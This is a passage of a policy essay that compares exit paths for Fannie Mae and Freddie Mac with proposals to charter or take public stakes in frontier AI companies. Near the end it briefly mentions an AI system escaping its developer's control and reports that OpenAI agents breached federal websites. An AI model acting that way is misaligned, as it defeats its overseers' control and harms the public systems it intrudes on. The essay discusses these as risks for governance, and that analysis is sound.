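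The table shows how the value would be divided if the Treasury exercised its warrants, with and without its $400 billion claim. It leaves out new investors and groups the other preferred shareholders with the common shareholders.

| Value of the two companies | Treasury's $400 billion claim | Treasury receives | Other shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $225 billion | Kept | $225 billion | Nothing |
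| $225 billion | Treated as repaid | $180 billion | $45 billion |
| $1 trillion | Kept | $879 billion | $121 billion |
| $1 trillion | Treated as repaid | $799 billion | $201 billion |

At KBW's valuation, private shareholders get something only if the Treasury gives up part of its claim. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, who owns shares in both companies, wants the Treasury to do this. McAlinden's *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman* (2026) reports his argument that the $300 billion the companies have paid should count as full repayment of the $191 billion they received. But the rescue agreements treated those payments as dividends, so canceling the claim would be a gift to the other shareholders. Converting the claim into common stock would leave those shareholders with very little. GlobeSt's *Investors Face Major Losses if Fannie, Freddie Conservatorships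 End* (2025) describes conversion as the first of two main approaches that CBO examined.

By November 2026 the push to privatize had collapsed. Kaufman (2026), in *Fannie and Freddie Are Staying Put*, puts the companies' combined capital shortfall at $328 billion. A planned $30 billion share sale would have covered about 9 percent of it. Fannie Mae alone was short $187 billion, or 13 years of profit at its 2025 rate. The shortfall is this large because the Treasury's preferred shares do not count as regulatory capital. Mortgage rates had also passed 7 percent, which made it hard to defend any plan that might raise them further.

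Politics also made a quick release less likely. Volkova (2026) reported in *Pulte's new intelligence role clouds FHFA agenda* that people in the mortgage industry had worried since June that a second job in intelligence would distract FHFA's director, Bill Pulte. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, Blake (2026) reported in *What midterm blue tsunami could mean for 'frozen' housing market*. Kaufman adds that leading Democrats want any release to include congressional oversight and protection for affordable housing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still points to 2027 or 2028 for a release.

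### The choices that remain

The Trump administration's preferred ending, a release with an unpriced guarantee, would not need a new law. It would let private investors supply capital and would probably change mortgage rates least. It would also recreate the arrangement that failed in 2008, though with more capital and a stronger regulator. Lucas (2025), in *Reprivatizing Fannie and Freddie*, expects government backing to continue after a release because the companies are so important to the economy. Taxpayers would then carry the risk without being paid for it, while shareholders and borrowers shared the subsidy.

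An explicit guarantee would let the government charge for that risk. The companies guarantee about $6.6 trillion of mortgages, so a fee of 10 basis points would bring in $6.6 billion a year. Covering every bond would require an act of Congress, but the Treasury could start by collecting the fee it has always waived for its existing promise of support. However, a later administration under pressure over mortgage rates could set the fee too low.

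Susan Wachter, a housing finance economist at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued for regulating the two companies as utilities, much as states regulate electricity companies. A regulator would set guarantee fees just high enough to cover costs and give shareholders a fair return. Suppose a $300,000 mortgage requires $12,000 of capital and shareholders are allowed a 10 percent return, or $1,200 a year. If the capital earns 5 percent in safe bonds, that provides $600, and the fee must supply the other $600. Adding $300 each for expected defaults, running costs and government backing brings the annual fee to $1,500, or 50 basis points of the loan.

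The utility model weakens the incentive that drove the old companies to grow, since the regulator can cut the fee if extra risk produces extra profit. In her wider research, Wachter also blames competition between issuers of mortgage securities for the fall in lending standards before 2008, which is a reason to prefer two closely regulated companies to many rivals. Electricity companies are often accused of building too much because they earn a return on everything they build. A mortgage utility with the same incentive would hold too much capital, which would at least protect taxpayers. But the model needs a regulator willing to set fees that cover the real risk, and since *Collins v. Yellen* a president who wants cheaper mortgages can dismiss a regulator who sets fees at that level.

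Receivership would cancel most of the old shareholders' claims and show future investors that the government is willing to use it. A Cato Institute witness told Congress that receivership in 2008 could have protected taxpayers from loss. It would be much harder to justify now that both companies are profitable and have positive net worth. Shareholders would sue, and the government would still have to find a buyer for whatever replaced the companies.

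Permanent public ownership would end the conflict between shareholders and the public mission. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group that opposes privatization, argues that private owners would make mortgages harder to get in a downturn. The government's record since 2008 gives that some support, because the companies kept guaranteeing loans when private investors had left. The disadvantage is that politicians would control who gets credit and at what price. Ackman raises this concern about a future Democratic administration, but it applies equally to a Republican one.

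Budget accounting can make an expensive way of ending the charter look free. *Seven Things to Know About CBO's Budgetary Treatment of Potential Changes* (2025), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), describes how the agency would estimate the effects of selling the Treasury's stake and releasing the companies. The table applies CBO's tests of control and ownership, along with the usual federal rules for loan guarantees, to each ending.

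| Ending | Who bears a severe loss | Likely budget treatment | Whether it needs a new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with an unpriced guarantee | Shareholders, then taxpayers without a fee | No recorded cost once the government gives up ownership and control | No |
| Explicit paid guarantee | Shareholders, then taxpayers in return for a fee | Expected lifetime cost, less fees | Yes, for a full guarantee |
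| Regulated utility | Shareholders, then taxpayers if the government backs it | Depends on the guarantee | Probably |
| Receivership and sale | Existing shareholders first | In the budget until the government sells the new companies | No |
| Permanent public ownership | Taxpayers | In the budget, as CBO counts the companies now | Yes, to make it permanent |

The unpriced guarantee looks best in the budget because its cost no longer appears there. A gradual sale would delay this effect, since the Treasury could remain the largest owner for years, giving CBO grounds to keep counting the companies as part of the government.

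### Exit terms to write at the start

None of these companies' original charters included a workable plan for ending the charter. Congress wrote Sallie Mae's exit plan more than 20 years after creating the company, when its managers wanted to give up its charter. Sallie Mae's exit therefore shows that good terms can work when a company is willing to leave, but not that they would bind an unwilling one.

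Even so, a drafter could put most of the 1996 terms in a charter from the first day. These include separating old debt from new business, funding a trust for the last bonds and giving the public a share of any later rise in the stock. The charter should also charge a fee for government backing, to give the owners a reason to give up the charter later. It should state how much a rescued company must pay before its debt to the government counts as settled, because the $400 billion dispute arose from the lack of such a term in the 2008 agreements.

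An end date needs more care for a mortgage company than it did for Sallie Mae. Suppose a charter expires in 2050 and the company cannot issue bonds that mature after that date. In 2045 it could sell only bonds of five years or less, even if it was still buying thirty-year mortgages, and rising interest rates could ruin it, as they nearly ruined Fannie Mae in the early 1980s. The charter would have to stop those purchases many years earlier and require the company to set aside capital for guarantees that would outlast it.

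Other conditions depend on events after the charter is signed. Drafters cannot ensure that markets will be calm when the end date arrives, or stop a later Congress from extending the charter. They can partly control whether the company has rivals. The charter can keep the company's privileges small enough for others to compete, and require the regulator to report every few years on whether those competitors could take over its work. If the regulator reports for decades that they could not, the charter is unlikely to end on schedule.

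## Judging proposals to charter frontier AI companies

No AI company has a federal charter like Fannie Mae's, but several proposals would give the companies that build the most advanced AI systems some features of one. Some would grant public privileges to a private company, while others would make the government a shareholder or a guarantor of debt. One proposes a "charter" that is really a license.

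### What the government would give and get

The proposal closest to Fannie Mae comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) considers who should own and control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In one version, a single American company, "AGI Corp", sells shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments. Friendly governments could give it subsidies, tax breaks and regulatory waivers, and restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips. It could buy rivals without antitrust officials interfering. The US government would pledge not to nationalize it or impose confiscatory taxes. In return, the government would keep its power to tax and regulate the company, and the company would have a long enough lead to slow down if its systems became dangerous.

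Bostrom also describes a version with several companies and without the subsidies, the curbs on rivals or the acquisitions. This version is close to how the industry works now. He doesn't choose between it and the single-company version.

Forethought, a research organization, has explored a consortium of governments in two publications. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, models it on the satellite consortium that COMSAT managed. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note by MacAskill, adds a draft treaty under which nine democracies would found the project and the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Members would stop developing the most advanced systems outside the project, which would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work.

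*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading technology companies. The allies and companies would share the cost, and the US government would probably have the final say.

Other proposals would give the public shares without a charter. According to Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would claim 50 percent of every "systemically important" company in the AI industry, from developers to chip makers. Its goal is to pay every American an annual sum. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that in June 2026 President Trump was planning to discuss with AI companies how Americans might get equity in them, although no legal mechanism for this existed.

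A month later, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. Trump told TIME (2026) in late September that he would not nationalize the leading AI companies. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that he said "I might" about taking shares in them. The administration and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

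In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, also raised the idea of public support for debt when she spoke of a government "backstop" to help finance the company's chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one leading company failed, others would take its place.

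Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would require every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States. Her announcement, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), describes constant federal oversight and strict safety rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) adds that the plan would split AI from the big technology platforms and add union and public-interest seats to boards. Her article in The Capitol Forum, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), begins with a 19-year-old who, by her account, died after ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical information.

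| Proposal | What the government gives | What the government or public gets | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's single company | Subsidies, curbs on rivals, pledges against nationalization | Taxes, regulation and a developer able to slow down | Working paper |
| Forethought's consortium | Money and a ban on outside projects | For the US, 52 percent of the votes and a share of profits | Work in progress |
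| Belfield's partnership | Money, permits, energy and security | First access and probably the final say | Research paper |
| Sanders's bill | Nothing in exchange for the shares | Half of each company | Introduced in summer 2026 |
| OpenAI's reported offer | Nothing stated | 5 percent of the company | Trump undecided in autumn 2026 |
| Debt backstop | A guarantee | Faster construction of data centers | Withdrawn in November 2025 |
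| Jayapal's charter | Permission to operate | Safety duties and seats on boards | Still a framework in late November 2026 |

Sanders's bill will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it becomes law first.

Jayapal's charter differs most from Fannie Mae's, because every company would need one and none would gain an advantage over other charter holders. It could still become a privilege if only the largest companies could afford to meet the conditions. If compliance cost $200 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 1 percent of it, while a start-up with $100 million could not operate.

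### Why the proposers fear a government monopoly

Bostrom mainly compares his plan with a secret national project like the Manhattan Project. He notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about that project, and that Harry Truman didn't know about it while he was vice president. AGI could automate policing, propaganda and military work, so a government that controlled it might not need many people's cooperation to seize or keep power. Under Bostrom's plan, the company and the government would each have enough power to check the other. He also trusts property law more than an untested institution, because courts and investors already understand it.

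He argues as well that a company open to foreign investors would be fairer to the rest of the world. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person owns everything. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population. If each had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be

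1 − 0.042 = 0.958.

Bostrom puts the figure for worldwide stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal. But that figure covers stocks in general, and AGI Corp's shareholders might be a much narrower group. A share of the profits also may not come with a share of control.

MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project, because he thinks no single country should control AI far more capable than people. He also wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly, so that it could pause for a few months without a competitor overtaking it. He worries that such a project could itself concentrate power or become too bureaucratic.

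Belfield uses his own judgment to rank private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. The private project is the most feasible but ranks last on legitimacy, security and safety. Belfield thinks nationalization is unlikely because buying the companies could cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would provoke long legal fights.

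Bill Pulte's control of the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gives some support to the fear of government control. But AGI Corp would also be a monopoly, and private ownership alone would not stop its leaders from abusing their position.

### AGI Corp and the decisions in a charter

Bostrom compares AGI Corp with the Manhattan Project, international consortia and defense contractors, but never mentions Fannie Mae. Testing AGI Corp against the mortgage companies' record therefore raises questions he did not set out to answer.

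His privileges resemble Fannie Mae's, but their value would come from a different source. As an illustration, suppose AGI Corp has $100 billion of debt and borrows at 40 basis points less than it otherwise would, about the advantage that CBO and Passmore estimated for the mortgage companies. It saves

$100 billion × 0.40% = $400 million a year.

That is less than 0.05% of the $850 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in June 2026. The curbs on rivals could be worth far more. If AGI Corp would earn $30 billion a year with competitors and $60 billion without them, its protected position is worth $30 billion a year, 75 times what it saves by borrowing cheaply. A guarantee fee like the one proposed for Fannie Mae would recover very little of this. Congress could instead auction the protected position for a fixed term, much as CBO's director suggested letting other firms bid for the mortgage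 companies' charters.

Bostrom's proposed pledges against nationalization could also lower the company's cost of raising equity. Suppose investors expect the company to earn $30 billion a year indefinitely. If they require a 15 percent return because they fear confiscation, they will value it at $200 billion. If the pledges persuade them to accept 12 percent, they will value it at $250 billion. The government would spend no money, but it would give up a power that it may later want.

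Capital would protect the public less than it does at a mortgage company. AGI Corp might have plenty of capital to cover business losses, but an AI system that helped someone spread a disease, or that escaped its developer's control, could cause harm far greater than the company's value. If the damage came to $5 trillion, the entire $850 billion value of a company like OpenAI would cover 17 percent of it, and the shares would probably have collapsed before a court awarded anything. The owners would therefore have too little reason to prevent the worst accidents, even without a government guarantee.

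Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, has drawn a more drastic conclusion from this problem. In *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, Feeley (2026) reads him as arguing that only the government can bear the AI companies' liability, and quotes him saying that they should ask it to "nationalise us, please". Nationalization would change who pays for an accident without making one less likely. Belfield's proposals for domestic regulation are more useful. Under them, a developer would have to show that a large training run, the computation that produces a new AI model, was acceptably safe, and regulators might eventually have to approve it in advance.

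The public mission of Bostrom's proposed AGI Corp could be as vague as Fannie Mae's. He would let the company be an ordinary corporation or a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. He expects profit to remain a strong motive either way. Yet his best argument for a single company is that it would be better able to delay a dangerous system. The charter should specify who can order a delay and on what evidence. Otherwise, if a six-month delay would cost $15 billion in profit, the directors would have to decide how much of their shareholders' money to give up.

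His share structure makes this harder to predict. In his example, Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares 10 and Class C shares 1,000, and founders might receive Class C shares. If the company issued 900 million Class A shares, 90 million Class B and 10 million Class C, Class C holders would have 1 percent of the profits and about 85 percent of the votes. Founders who cared about safety could order the delay and give up little profit themselves, but the other shareholders could not stop founders who wanted to press ahead. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that ideally both profits and votes would be widely spread.

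He expects AI to develop too quickly for ordinary rule-making. He might be right, since OFHEO's capital test took ten years to complete and was out of date when it arrived. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials stationed inside the company or a board that monitors it continuously. Such officials would learn about problems sooner, but if they also helped make decisions, they would share responsibility for the results, as FHFA's director does when he chairs the boards of companies he regulates.

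More seriously, a regulator that supervises only one company depends on that company to explain what is possible. If AGI Corp claimed that a safety test would take two years, officials could not point to a competitor that had done it in three months. The government would need its own researchers and computers, with funding that the company could not influence.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. The president can dismiss FHFA's director, so concern about White House control is reasonable. If there were only one company to audit, however, losing that client would put the auditors out of business. They would need public money or a fee that the company could not withhold.

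AGI Corp most resembles Fannie Mae in its political risks. Bostrom recommends that AGI companies strengthen their lobbying to resist nationalization, and that influential people everywhere own shares, which would give them a reason to defend the companies. He points out that defense contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in important political districts. An AI company may be more exposed than a contractor, because it could make huge profits while employing few people and being blamed for lost jobs.

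Shareholders lose money when a good safety rule lowers the share price, as well as when a government confiscates their shares. Bostrom suggests that a single country might own up to 20 percent of AGI Corp. If a rule reduced the value of an $850 billion company by a tenth, a government with that stake would lose $17 billion, so it would have a strong reason to oppose even a sensible rule. A charter could promise compensation if the government seized shares but state that the government would owe nothing if a safety rule lowered their price. It could also bar legislators and regulators from owning shares.

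Bostrom does not include a procedure for insolvency. AGI Corp would have no rival to take over its customers, so its creditors could reasonably expect a rescue, and officials would find it hard to persuade them otherwise. But his protections against seizure could prevent a rescue from working. He would spread data centers across several countries, and he suggests letting foreign governments shut them down remotely if the United States tried to expropriate the company. In one arrangement, the data centers would run only while enough governments kept sending coded messages, so any two-thirds of the governments, for example, could shut them down by withholding their messages.

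If the US government took over AGI Corp as FHFA took over Fannie Mae, foreign shareholders might call it expropriation and use their codes to turn off the machines. The charter would have to define when a takeover was legitimate, such as after a default or a serious safety failure, and foreign governments would have to accept that definition before they received the codes.

The company has no end date either. Bostrom intends it only for the period before AI becomes far more capable than people, after which he thinks governments may need entirely different institutions. But he also wants officials to renew their pledges periodically and, ideally, to write them into laws and treaties. Those commitments might make AGI Corp's privileges harder for a later Congress to withdraw than Fannie Mae's. A safer design would let the privileges expire and keep only the protection against uncompensated seizure.

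Most of these problems would be smaller in the version with several companies. Regulators could compare them, customers could switch, and no company would have restrictions on its rivals to defend. The pledges and the influential shareholders would remain, so the companies could still lobby together against rules that lowered all their profits. But competition would leave each company less free to pause, and that danger is why Bostrom and MacAskill find a monopoly attractive.

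### Consortium votes and contracts

A consortium can separate ownership of the project from the companies that do the work. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the project would own the AI systems and could hire another developer if the first performed badly. Governments never had this way to discipline Fannie Mae. But if the members banned training outside the project for ten years, there might be no other developer left to hire. Awarding parts of the work to two companies from the start would keep a replacement available.

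MacAskill takes the voting rules from Intelsat, where the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes. For important decisions it needed another 12.5 percent, so it had to win over at least one European member. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra share it needed fell to 8.5 percent for decisions on matters such as budgets and launches. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. In 1973 a permanent agreement replaced the interim one and capped the American share at 40 percent.

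His AGI project would give 52 percent of the equity to the United States and 15 percent to the other founders combined. Another 10 percent would go to cooperating countries, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would have to persuade five others.

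The rule has a flaw that would matter in a real treaty. Companies could buy the 23 percent but could not vote. If they bought all of it and only the remaining shares counted, the American share of the votes would be

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%,

just over two-thirds. MacAskill's summary still requires the founders' agreement, but his draft treaty text asks only for two-thirds of the votes. Under that text, the United States could make every major decision alone. The treaty could prevent this by repeating the founders' condition or by capping any country's share of the votes.

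The project would also decide whether anyone else could carry out a large training run, so it would regulate its potential competitors, a power Fannie Mae never had. MacAskill wants this monopoly for safety reasons, but a project that was merely slow or incompetent could use the same power to hide how far behind it had fallen. An outside body should judge requests to train models outside the project.

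His draft handles exit better than Bostrom's plan does. It is an interim treaty, and its members would have to negotiate a lasting arrangement within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This requirement does not set an expiry date for the interim terms, so members that benefited from them could stall. Still, Intelsat's members did use their renegotiation to reduce American control.

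Money may be the greatest obstacle. MacAskill notes that on current trends the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he would like the project to fund runs perhaps three to ten times as large as would otherwise happen. The American share of even a $1 trillion run would be $520 billion. Belfield expects governments to borrow for such a project, which would be politically painful but honest because it would add to their recorded debt. An AI partnership could tempt governments to keep the debt off their books, as Congress did with Fannie Mae's in 1968.

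Belfield models his partnership on the F-35 fighter program, in which allies helped pay for an aircraft made mainly by one American contractor. He acknowledges that the program became notorious for delays and cost overruns. His partnership would at least start with a pilot project, so governments could stop before spending most of the money. Later it could absorb the remaining private projects and buy up the best chips, perhaps all of them. Governments would then depend on it much as they depend on the F-35's maker, and stopping would be far harder.

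Forethought accepts that satellites are an imperfect precedent, because AGI has greater military importance, private companies have led its development, and the United States relies more on allies for the necessary chips than it did for satellite technology. The reliance on allies helps the proposal, since it gives them something to bargain with, but AGI's military importance makes Washington less likely to honor a vote it dislikes. COMSAT's owners also bore their own losses, and the company had nothing like AGI's power to harm outsiders, so its quiet exit is weak evidence that an AGI consortium would end as quietly.

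### Public shares without a charter

Sanders's bill and OpenAI's reported offer address the simpler question of how the public should share in the industry's profits. Wu distinguishes sharing profits from strengthening public oversight, and a shareholding can do either without the other. A fund could own half of a company's shares and have no votes, or own very few and hold a seat on the board.

Five percent of OpenAI would have been worth about $42.5 billion at its June valuation. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron 2026) puts Sanders's fund at $7 trillion. If the fund paid out 4 percent a year, each of about 340 million Americans would receive roughly $820. That would be a substantial benefit, especially to poorer families, but it would also give voters a personal reason to dislike any rule that reduced it. A safety measure that cut the companies' value by 10 percent would cost the fund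 $700 billion.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects from the right that Sanders's plan would give the government major control over the companies and a reason to keep them from ever failing. The Treasury's experience with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac partly supports this. Congress felt little pressure to replace the two companies while they were sending the Treasury large sums. But the government already had reasons to protect Fannie Mae in 2008, when it owned no shares in the company, so a public stake can strengthen the expectation of a rescue without being its main cause.

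The prospect of a fund has not softened Sanders's own position on safety. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. If Congress had already passed his fund, the ban would probably have wiped out much of the fund's value, and legislators who voted for safety would have been voting against their constituents' dividends.

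Supporters of public ownership think critics ignore its advantages. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues from the left that public stakes in major companies can bring civic as well as financial benefits. AI also depends partly on public goods such as federally funded research, which gives taxpayers a fair claim to a return. A tax on profits would satisfy much of that claim without tying the government to particular companies. However, companies can shift profits abroad, and owning shares would also let the government gain when the stock rises.

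OpenAI's offer deserves more suspicion than the bill, because a company rarely gives away $42.5 billion for nothing. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. Anthropic denies that it discussed a stake, which weakens the suggestion in its case. A government that had accepted shares in OpenAI might hesitate to impose a costly rule on the company or let it collapse, even if nobody had promised anything. Fannie Mae's investors inferred a government guarantee from similar hints.

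Trump appears to judge government stakes in companies mainly by their returns. He told TIME that the government's 10 percent stake in the chip maker Intel had made about $60 billion. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which Washington now owns shares and says it has no exit strategy for them. If the government takes shares in AI companies, an independent fund should hold them without voting rights, sell them on a published schedule and have no contact with safety regulators. Those rules would weaken the government's incentive to protect the companies but not remove it, because a president would still know how much the fund could lose.

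### How far the mortgage comparison holds

Only a few of these writers compare AI with Fannie Mae. Feeley does so directly, but the comparison concerns the debt behind data centers, not a charter for an AI company. Michel's *Never Truly Private* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, uses the two mortgage companies to warn against new entanglements between government and companies in general. The comparisons with AGI Corp, the consortium and the public stakes are inferences from the mortgage companies' record.

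Implicit government guarantees are strongest when the country depends on one supplier. By 2008, closing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have stopped much of the mortgage market. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all ran on one chartered AI company's systems, the government might likewise have to keep that company running, even if its shareholders and managers deserved to lose everything.

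The best objection to the comparison is that several companies now build advanced AI. Sacks relied on this objection when he ruled out a bailout. If an AI company failed, its customers could move to another, and a buyer could take over its models and staff. Fannie Mae had only one comparable competitor, which failed with it. Rival AI companies could also fail together, because they buy similar chips, rely on many of the same investors and would all suffer if customers decided AI was worth less than they had thought. Even then, creditors might lose money while the models remained usable.

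Belfield points to another reason the government might step in. Technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and much of that value depends on profits from AI. He thinks no US government would want to damage the stock market by cutting these companies out of AI. The same fear could lead to a rescue, although a fall in share prices spreads losses among people who expected to bear some risk, whereas the danger in 2008 was a default on debt that banks had treated as almost perfectly safe.

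How much the AI industry relies on debt therefore matters. Developers have raised a great deal of money by selling shares, and Bostrom wrote in 2025 that private investors had so far supplied enough capital. Shareholders can lose everything without causing a default. But developers also use data centers that other firms build with borrowed money, which weakens the claim that the industry runs on equity.

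Feeley cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the world will spend about $2.9 trillion on data centers through 2028. The largest technology companies' own cash would cover about $1.4 trillion, and private lenders might supply $800 billion of the rest. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, owed $35.6 billion in mid-2026. The chip maker Nvidia has promised to cover up to $105 billion if OpenAI defaults on certain data center leases. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia for any such loss, but Feeley observes that this promise would be worthless if OpenAI defaulted, which is the only time Nvidia would need it.

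The chips securing these loans also lose value much faster than houses do. Feeley reports that the rental price of one widely used Nvidia chip fell by about 57 percent in roughly two years. Suppose a lender lends $80 million against $100 million of such chips, with the principal repaid evenly over six years. After two years the borrower still owes about $53 million. If the chips' value has fallen as much as their rent, they are worth $43 million, and the lender loses about $10 million if the borrower defaults.

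Feeley predicts that Washington will regard data centers as strategic and not let them shut down, leaving private lenders with the gains and the public with the losses. The essay is a personal newsletter with second-hand figures, and its prediction is less convincing than its account of the debt. A bankrupt data center can keep operating under a new owner who bought it cheaply, so the government can keep it running without rescuing its lenders. Much of the debt also has a private backer, whereas Fannie Mae's creditors relied on taxpayers. Meta, for example, could lose up to $68.4 billion on data center ventures that it does not include in its own accounts.

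Antimonopoly groups want the government to prepare for a crash. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sherer urges officials to get ready now to refuse rescue requests. A refusal will be more believable if regulators limit how much data center debt banks and insurers can hold, and if a court can quickly transfer a failed company's computers and contracts. Neither safeguard was in place when Fannie Mae's creditors ignored official denials of a government guarantee.

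The comparison is weakest for the gravest dangers. Capital can cover losses from mortgage defaults, but it cannot undo a pandemic or recover a dangerous model that someone has stolen and copied. When TIME asked Trump about reports that OpenAI's AI agents had breached federal websites, he threatened the companies with unacceptable penalties. A fine punishes a company after the harm and works only if the company survives to pay it. For these dangers, a charter needs officials who can inspect a system before its release and block it, and who lose nothing by blocking it.
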